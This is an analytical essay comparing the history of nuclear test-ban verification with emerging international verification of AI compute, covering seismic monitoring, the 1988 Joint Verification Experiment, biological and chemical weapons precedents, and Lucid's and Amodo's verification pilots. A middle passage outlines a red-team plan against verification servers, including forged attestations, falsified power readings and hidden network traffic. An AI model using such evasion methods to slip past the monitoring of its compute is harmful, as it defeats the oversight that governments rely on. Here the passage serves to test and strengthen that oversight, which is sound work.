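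The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985, so the seismologists at first measured background noise and how well the rock carried waves from earthquakes. In September 1987 Soviet engineers also set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons for them to record. The stations had little background noise, and the rock carried seismic waves efficiently, including the high frequencies that fade quickly in many other places. Small explosions would therefore be easier to detect there than experience in Nevada suggested.

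When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the hosts had the Americans switch off their instruments during each explosion, so the stations did not record the events that a treaty would have needed them for. Their main effect was political. In the talks of early 1963, Moscow had been willing to accept only three unmanned stations, and now it had American scientists living and working near its test site. Opponents of a ban could still doubt the seismology, but they could no longer say that the Soviet Union would never allow American scientists to work there. Moscow had risked little, since the NRDC couldn't hold it to anything and the arrangement could have ended at any time.

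### The Joint Verification Experiment

The official experiment of 1988 dealt with a narrower problem. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the 150-kiloton limit of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which both had signed but neither had ratified. Soviet officials denied it. The charge depended on the formula analysts used to convert seismic magnitude into yield, and they could not settle that formula from distant recordings without some explosions of known yield.

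On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion called Kearsarge in Nevada. On 14 September, American scientists measured a Soviet one, Shagan, in Kazakhstan. The American team used a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses show how much of it is left at each moment. This gives the speed of the shock wave, and from that the yield, without a seismic formula. Seismologists recorded the same explosions from a distance, so they could check their estimates against an independent one. The two governments also exchanged the yields of several earlier tests, which was important because one explosion at each site is far too few to calculate an error rate.

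In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules for the treaty. The rules allowed each side to measure the other's larger tests at the test site. The treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

Amodo names the experiment as an inspiration for AI verification. It is a good model for the last step before an agreement takes effect but a poor one for early research, because both governments already had a treaty text and knew exactly which quantity they needed to measure. The method also works only if the host announces the explosion and lets foreigners drill next to it, so it could not have detected a secret test.

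### Why the designs stayed open

In 1959 Fedorov defended the experts' report against new data because his government was using it as the basis for a treaty. Members of the Group of Scientific Experts had much less reason to defend a particular design. When they replaced four data centres with one, no government had to give up anything it had won in a negotiation. The group also worked under a series of mandates, and reported at the end of each of the first three, in 1978, 1979 and 1984. A design therefore lasted only until the next report or test unless somebody could show that it was still the best.

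Sharing the data helped at least as much. From the first trials onwards, every participant was to have access to all of it. This would have helped in 1960, when the Americans dismissed the Soviet claim about the Kirgizia explosion for lack of records. A country taking part in the group's tests could check another's reading against data from its own stations. National agencies could also compare the published event lists with their own and count the events the Arlington centre had missed or listed in error. The US Geological Survey used the lists from the third test to improve its own catalogue.

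The 1988 experiment went further, since each side brought its own instruments to the other's explosion. If the American and Soviet figures for Shagan had differed, the two sides would have had to look for the cause in their equipment or calculations, rather than blame records that one of them had withheld.

### Twenty years of testing

Khrushchev objected in 1958 that studying controls before agreeing on a ban would only cause delay. The Group of Scientific Experts is the best evidence for that view. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s, well before the group first met, monitoring had reached the level the United States asked for in 1963. The nuclear powers carried out several hundred more underground tests while the group refined the data exchange. A government that didn't want a ban could appear constructive by supporting the group, without giving anything up.

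However, the group does not appear to have prevented any treaty. A brief attempt to negotiate one in the late 1970s failed while the group was still working on its first designs, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing for reasons that had little to do with seismology. When governments were ready, they completed the treaty in less than three years, partly because they could take over a monitoring system that scientists from both blocs had already tried out. The treaty has not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, but the monitoring network is operating.

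So the substitution argument seems right about some governments' motives but weak as an argument against the testing. If the group's mandate had stated what performance would be good enough, governments would have needed another excuse once the network reached that level. But they would have had to agree on that standard first, and they probably agreed to the group partly because its mandate didn't set one.

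### Lucid's testbed and Amodo's pilot

Engineers have begun comparable tests of AI verification, though so far with friendly hosts. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the company's plan for a testbed on H100 servers, hosted by a government-funded research institute that the company doesn't name. The first version has two servers with eight chips each, and the servers will keep doing the institute's ordinary work during the tests.

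Lucid builds the system and repairs it. The institute's attackers write their own test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance, and Lucid and the institute agree on publication rules before testing starts. This makes it harder for Lucid to steer the tests or hide a failure. The attackers will try to replace the memory chips that hold the servers' basic software with their own. They also plan to forge attestations, falsify power readings, hide network traffic and open the machines.

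Lucid's system is meant to support claims about where the servers are, whether their work matches a signed list of declared jobs, and which model they have loaded. Separate devices record evidence for each claim, and another machine inside the cluster compares the evidence with the list and issues a signed receipt. This version relies heavily on the chips' own security features, unlike Amodo's pilot, which re-runs samples of work. Lucid intends to add recomputation later.

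The company expects the project to take 18 months. Its targets include detecting an unauthorised move of the chips and estimating from their power use, to within 10%, how much computing they did. How much a 10% error matters depends on whether the servers' estimates are wrong in the same direction. In the imaginary fleet of 200,000 chips from Cankaya's draft, the work of 20,000 chips could go unnoticed if every server's estimate were 10% too low. That is twice the number that Baker and colleagues would associate with large-scale AI development. But if the errors on the fleet's 25,000 eight-chip servers were independent, they would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically be off by the work of only about 130 chips. A cheat would try to push all the errors in the same direction. A published error rate is therefore of limited use unless the testers also publish how the errors on different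 servers are related.

Lucid Computing acknowledges the limits of its plan. Sixteen chips are far fewer than a frontier cluster has, nobody knows how to extend the design to a hundred thousand, and it can't check chips that the operator hasn't declared. The company says the result will not be good enough for a treaty. If the system survives, it will have withstood attacks by only one paid team over 18 months, but that is still much more testing than any other AI verification system is known to have withstood.

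Amodo has less to report on attacks. In a survey of the field cited by Lucid, Amodo found significant progress on the underlying algorithms but judged most of the work needed to deploy them to be off track, including securing the computers that do the recomputation and making sure that network taps are installed correctly. It also found that nobody had started attacking a recomputation system. Neither company's account of its work contains a measured result, so for now both pilots are evidence that engineers are building these systems, but not that the systems work.

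Lucid Computing's *ai infra field guide* also offers outside researchers free use of a cabinet for experiments in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing what they find. The company does not guarantee that the cabinet will contain AI chips, so the site is better suited to testing sensors, cables and access controls than to checking real AI work.

### Grants and public programmes

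*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop on these methods, where FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers. The organisers offered small, quick research grants, and RAND was hiring people to build prototypes alongside Amodo and Lucid. Participants focused particularly on proving which version of a model is running, because current methods could probably do it and companies have their own reasons to want it, such as detecting whether an insider has tampered with their model. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype. This work would give engineers a lot of practice without any treaty, but only on the claims that companies want to prove.

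Public programmes are at an early stage. The UK's AI Security Institute has run its confidential-computing pilot, and a public institute is paying for Lucid's attackers. In the United States, IFP has recommended that countries with national AI institutes build technical capacity for verification together. Researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other Chinese institutions launched a research network on AI development and safety in early 2025, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. However, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that Beijing still lacks a body with real authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. If so, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has no obvious Chinese partner for planning a joint test.

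### Research that both countries can trust

Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve that includes scholars from both countries, published a paper through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. They call for "mutually trusted R&D" on verification mechanisms to prepare for AI systems whose risks may justify more ambitious agreements. They stress that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, with officials and companies involved. They don't ask either government to commit to a particular mechanism.

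Verification may be a safer subject for cooperation than most AI research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares research areas by how far joint work might spread dangerous capabilities or sensitive information, and finds verification mechanisms among the more suitable. Improving a network tap, for example, doesn't help anyone train a more capable model, though knowing how the tap works might help them evade it.

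The two countries would also need equipment that neither suspects. The network-tap design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. When the system needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together through a digital version of a coin flip, so neither can control the result. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. At that price, American and Chinese laboratories could each build one from the same published design and compare results without exporting any hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a much bigger project, a data centre that both sides could verify.

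Some Chinese scholars want similar tools. Dong favours tamper-evident records of which model an operator ran and what it did, along with safety tests that third parties can repeat. The records would show something close to one of the claims Lucid is trying to verify. They would be a natural place to start, because they involve neither a compute threshold nor a decision about who is ahead.

Officials have so far aimed lower. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use talks around a summit in Shenzhen to work out how to share ways of testing advanced AI systems. The planned incident channel was still not working then, according to VOA's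 *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Parallel work may be more realistic than joint work for now. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer while binding agreements remain out of reach. Daley suggests starting verification in much the same way, with national or unofficial exercises that later come together. He wants government agencies, AI laboratories, chipmakers, cloud companies and independent scientists to measure what each verification system can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Speed matters because an inspector who discovers a prohibited training run after someone has copied the model is too late to stop the model from spreading.

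Daley considers the Group of Scientific Experts an imperfect precedent because it took two decades and could rely on established arms-control institutions. He wants short cycles that allow revision. Even Lucid's 18 months is a long time in this field. If the estimates that make compute thresholds go out of date are right, the computing needed for a given capability would fall at least fivefold in that time, and perhaps more than four hundredfold. A fall that large would invalidate a test of whether a particular threshold is low enough, but would have much less effect on a test of whether a device can identify which model is running. The first cycles could therefore focus on mechanisms and leave thresholds until later.

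Testing in parallel also makes negative results hard to check, a problem the seismologists mostly avoided. Chinese engineers can repeat an attack that an American team publishes, but if the team reports that every attack failed, the engineers can only guess how hard it tried. A government that plans to cheat would rather keep a good attack secret than see the flaw repaired, and so might one that wants to spy through the device. Every country in the 1984 test measured the same earthquakes, but in AI the most informative events are successful attacks, and the people best at them often work for intelligence agencies.

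## How far the seismic case applies to AI

Seismologists had another advantage. Dozens of countries could exchange earthquake records freely because nobody owns an earthquake and the records reveal no company's trade secrets. In AI, the innocent event that a monitor has to distinguish from a violation is part of someone's business, and the owner has good reasons to keep the details private.

Both nuclear superpowers were interested in using nuclear explosives for mining or digging canals, but on a seismogram such a blast looks like a weapons test. Mauricio Baker's 2023 study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the treaty they made on peaceful explosions. The treaty limits the yield and lets inspectors visit the site if an explosion comes close enough to the limit, in some cases with a local seismic network and equipment for measuring yield. Even the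 Soviet Union, which had resisted inspectors for years, agreed to admit them where permitted and prohibited explosions were physically alike. From the start, AI negotiators would face the same difficulty of telling permitted activity from prohibited activity.

### What changes and what stays fixed

The physics of explosions stayed the same throughout the test-ban debate. A one-kiloton explosion in Kazakh rock produced the same seismic waves in 1996 as in 1963, so seismologists could combine new records with old ones and correct early mistakes by collecting more data. They needed eight to ten years after their first large budget to reach the monitoring capability Washington wanted.

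If AI verification took eight years, then even on the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, a threefold gain each year, a capability that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take about 1.5 × 10^20 (10^24 divided by 3^8). The sixteen H100 chips that the MIRI draft treaty leaves unmonitored could do that training in under three hours at full speed. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

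Changes in AI methods undermine compute thresholds and classifiers that learn to recognize training from today's power readings. They matter much less for some other mechanisms. Location checks based on signal delay rely on the speed of light, which no algorithm can change, and a chip count stays valid whatever the chips run.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification works because trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, and that AI has no similar way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Its examples include a radiation detector that distinguished types of missile by their neutrons, which experts developed for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The argument is right about a model's capabilities, since researchers who study the inner workings of models can't yet produce evidence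 that all AI experts would accept. But a treaty can instead limit chips and operations, which are physical. Experts can also disagree about physical measurements, as American and Soviet seismologists did in 1959 when they fitted different lines to the same few explosions.

### Watching from abroad

Seismologists could also start without the other side's permission. American scientists recorded Soviet tests from stations in other countries, and the 1996 treaty's monitoring network identified all six North Korean tests, although North Korea has never signed the treaty. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), which looks for precedents for governing proposals to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, points out that every signatory receives all of the network's data. Governments therefore don't have to rely on each other's accounts of what happened.

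Satellites can find a large data centre, but most of the mechanisms that would show what its chips are doing need the owner's cooperation. Engineers therefore can't do as seismologists did and spend years practising on a rival's real activity before there is an agreement.

It also weakens the fallback used in the 1963 treaty, which banned the tests that governments could detect from outside and left the rest for later. The nearest AI equivalent would be a limit on building very large data centres, with no rule about what they run. Such a limit would hold back permitted work as much as prohibited work. The ban on atmospheric tests restricted its members much less, because they could go on testing underground.

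Outsiders are better placed with AI in one respect. Baker notes that a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, whereas uranium mines and nuclear plants are scattered around the world.

### Other customers and shorter deadlines

The same seismogram was useful to an earthquake scientist, an intelligence analyst and a treaty inspector, so seismology kept receiving money when the talks failed. AI verification also has other customers. Companies want to know whether someone has tampered with their models, and American officials want to catch chip smugglers. But these customers usually face weaker opponents. A company guarding against a dishonest employee doesn't need a device that can withstand another state's engineers, so commercial funding may stop before the hardest part of the work. The history of Project Vela therefore supports AI verification less strongly than IFP suggests.

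Test-ban scientists also had a second chance. Governments failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests in 1963, but when they signed one in 1996 there were still tests to prevent. If AI develops as fast as the signatories of the Pacing the Frontier letter fear, governments may not get another chance. However, inspectors might have time to stop an individual AI violation, because a large training run takes weeks or months. A nuclear explosion is over almost at once, so seismologists can only report it afterwards.

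Daley also thinks that AI negotiators can borrow the methods of arms control but not its strategic logic. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equal and equally vulnerable. If a lead in AI could become decisive and permanent, the country behind might welcome monitoring, but the country ahead would have little reason to accept it. Daley therefore considers a weaker bargain, in which each side warns the other of large training runs but neither has to stop. Even that is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to last.

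### Three cases beyond the test ban

The test ban is a popular precedent partly because its technology eventually worked. *From Particles to Policy* concludes that "measurability is often a precondition for cooperation", drawing on precedents in which states cooperated. Testing that claim also requires cases in which the technical work failed, or succeeded but went unused.

| Case | Technical work | Outcome |
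|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | Conference of Experts, 1958; Group of Scientific Experts from 1976 | Limited treaty in 1963; comprehensive treaty signed in 1996, not in force |
| Protocol on biological weapons | Expert study agreed in 1991 | Talks collapsed in 2001 |
| Trilateral Initiative on warhead material | Joint development, 1996 to 2002 | States never used the technology |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Trial inspections before the text was finished in 1992 | In force since 1997 |

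The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification measures. When other governments wanted to negotiate some in 1991, the United States blocked the talks, arguing that no international body could verify the ban. It agreed only to an expert study of possible measures, called VEREX. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, considers the study's results vague and thinks it was mainly a placeholder for supporters of a protocol until American policy changed. According to the Arms Control Association, a special conference then accepted VEREX's conclusion that measures were available to strengthen the convention. Both accounts can be right, because a general finding that useful measures exist is enough to start negotiations, even if it doesn't settle which ones would work.

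That conference, in 1994, gave the negotiators a mandate that covered much more than compliance. Developing countries wanted technical assistance, and some of them wanted to end export controls. Russia wanted legal definitions of the convention's terms, and proposed threshold quantities of pathogens and toxins below which everyone would presume a facility was complying. Ward suspects the thresholds were meant to create "safe harbors" for weapons work, since the convention bans any quantity intended for hostile use. A compute threshold could shelter dangerous AI work in the same way if governments treat everything below it as harmless.

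By 2001 the negotiators had produced 343 pages full of disputed wording, which their chairman reduced to a compromise text of 218, according to USINFO (2001). The United States rejected it on 25 July. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, report that the United States argued inspections would endanger commercial secrets and biodefence programmes while having "almost no chance" of discovering anything useful at a guilty site. An official close to the talks told them that no other country had opposed the protocol. Ward thinks the talks would have reached an impasse anyway because several states were holding out for their own demands, but nobody can test that, since the United States withdrew first.

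VEREX succeeded in setting the agenda, and formal talks began within four years. But the goal of strengthening the convention was so broad that states with incompatible aims could join the same negotiation. AI scientists who name only a goal risk the same problem, although the goal of a test ban was much harder to interpret in conflicting ways.

**Warhead material.** The Trilateral Initiative had better technical results. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wanted inspectors to monitor plutonium and uranium from nuclear weapons without learning how the weapons were made. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* recounts that they first looked for an instrument that could not pick up secrets, and found none. They then let the instruments measure freely behind an "information barrier", which compares the secret reading with a public reference value and shows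 only "pass" or "fail". For example, plutonium counted as weapons-grade if it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.

The participants also used an informal adequacy standard. They chose sample sizes on the reasoning that a country that took back about 1% of the monitored stock might be making a strategic change. A 1% threshold might be too generous for AI. Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023, and 1% of those is almost 40,000, about four times as many as Baker and colleagues associate with large-scale AI development.

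In 2002 the working group reported "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. By then, a separate plutonium agreement had drawn attention away from the project, and the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in it than their predecessors. The two governments declared the project a success and left the next step to individual agreements with the IAEA. Nobody negotiated those agreements, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. Shea ran the IAEA's office for the project, so he had reason to rate its work highly, and he concedes that significant practical issues remained. Still, the project shows that rivals can spend six years developing a mechanism together and then not use it.

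An information barrier does nearly what AI engineers want their sealed computers to do. But the barrier needed a public reference value, such as the ratio of two isotopes, and nobody knows of an equivalent value for identifying a dangerous model.

While diplomats were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments mostly tested procedures by holding trial inspections at their own sites. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that these trials prepared governments for membership and gave them information for improving the draft. Confidentiality was a major concern because inspectors would have to check for very many chemicals, many with ordinary commercial uses. Nuclear inspectors had to track only plutonium, thorium and uranium, whose radioactivity makes them easier to detect.

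Britain held six practice "challenge" inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a site they suspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin describes how inspectors who had to fight for each bit of access became frustrated, especially if the building they finally entered was empty, and then grew more suspicious and demanded more. Britain responded with random selective access, in which inspectors choose a limited number of buildings to enter. The host doesn't have to open every building, but it can't predict which ones the inspectors will pick.

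Negotiators completed the convention in September 1992, after twelve years. Manley (2002), in *Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, counts more than 1,200 inspections in its first five years. This success was not due to the trials alone. openDemocracy reports that governments could agree on inspections for dual-use chemicals only because the chemical industry supported them, as companies wanted to be able to show that they weren't making weapons. AI companies might also want to prove that they are keeping to a limit. But a chemical company could comply and keep almost all its business, whereas a limit on training would restrict a frontier laboratory's main product. The convention's record also comes from inspections of declared sites, and in its first 25 years no member asked for the kind of challenge inspection that Britain had practised.

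These cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show that technical readiness doesn't reliably lead to agreement. The Trilateral Initiative had a nearly complete system but no agreement to use it. The 1963 test ban was agreed without needing a new system. The biological and trilateral projects lost American support under the same new administration, while seismology survived several changes of government because other people were using the instruments.

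### Baker's lessons from nuclear verification

Baker's study reduces the selection problem by reviewing three groups of nuclear agreements: treaties against the spread of weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. But states made at most a few known attempts at serious cheating under these systems, so the record is less impressive than it sounds. It also can't include any cheating that went undetected.

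Weaker systems did fail. The IAEA's original agreements concentrated on nuclear sites that states had declared, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones while such agreements were in force. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to those the inspectors visited. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed this, governments gave the IAEA stronger powers to look for undeclared sites. The original negotiators had apparently assumed, among other things, that national intelligence agencies would find and report secret facilities. Designers of AI verification would make the same assumption if they perfected the monitoring of declared chips and relied on intelligence agencies to find hidden ones.

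Baker is nevertheless cautiously optimistic about limits on training that requires thousands of specialised chips. Baker thinks the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed, if two things happen first: engineers develop secure, private and affordable ways to check hardware, and governments set up a limited system that they can expand. The IAEA's inspections began with research reactors. Its members could later approve some new inspection techniques by majority vote, but changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer. Governments have also admitted inspectors to sensitive places before. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.

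Several of the study's premises have changed since 2023. Baker then relied mainly on mechanisms built into chips, but by 2025 Baker and colleagues no longer expected these to withstand a state's attempts to defeat them. China is using more domestic chips, which makes the supply less concentrated, and reasoning models have weakened the link between training compute and capability. On the other hand, Baker thought in 2023 that governments gave AI security too little priority to accept costly inspections, and the incidents of 2026 have at least made them more willing to talk. New START's expiry in February 2026 shows that a treaty can lapse even when its verification system has a good record of detecting violations.

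### The IAEA's tools applied to AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes. It assesses how technically difficult each counterpart would be, whether states would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could be ready.

Of the three tools Krawec discusses in detail, a database of public information is the most feasible. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build an AI version from model releases, patents and shipping records without anyone's permission. Krawec considers voluntary reporting moderately feasible, because AI companies already publish descriptions of their models' abilities and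 risks but would have to agree to disclose more. A complete list of the hardware in every data centre gets a low rating, because no international body has the power to demand one.

In these examples, the tools that are easiest to introduce are also the easiest to evade, because a cheat can publish nothing. Hardware lists are rated low mainly for lack of authority, not lack of technology, which is consistent with Scher and Thiergart's view that governments could start counting chips immediately if they admitted each other's inspectors.

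Researchers could use the public database whether or not governments ever signed a treaty, as was true of the standard seismic stations of the 1960s. Krawec also suggests studying whether radar and thermal images from satellites can show how much energy a data centre uses. If they can, governments would have a modest AI equivalent of detecting nuclear tests from abroad.

### Which seismic lessons survive

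The warning against fixing numbers early applies even more strongly to AI because algorithms, unlike rock, change. Experience with biological weapons also shows that a state may want a threshold to protect what it does below it.

The distinction between detection and identification also applies to AI, and so does the need to test a design against determined cheats before governments rely on it. Joint testing is still worthwhile, but the Trilateral Initiative shows that it can produce a system that governments lack the will to use. The British exercises suggest that inspection procedures should be tested as thoroughly as devices. An engineer working alone on a network tap would not discover, for example, that an empty room can make an inspector more suspicious.

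The most reassuring lesson of the seismic case, that inadequate verification can improve with time, is the one that applies least to AI. The Geneva network looked inadequate in 1959 but would probably have become adequate, because seismologists were studying a fixed target, could record much of it from abroad and had other users to pay for their work while governments failed to agree. An AI mechanism that looks inadequate now may get worse if the methods it monitors change faster than engineers can improve it. Supporters of early proposals therefore can't use the seismic network's later vindication as evidence that today's AI mechanisms will mature. The comparison is most useful for mechanisms that depend on physical facts, such as chip counts and location timing, because research on those is likely to keep its value as algorithms improve.
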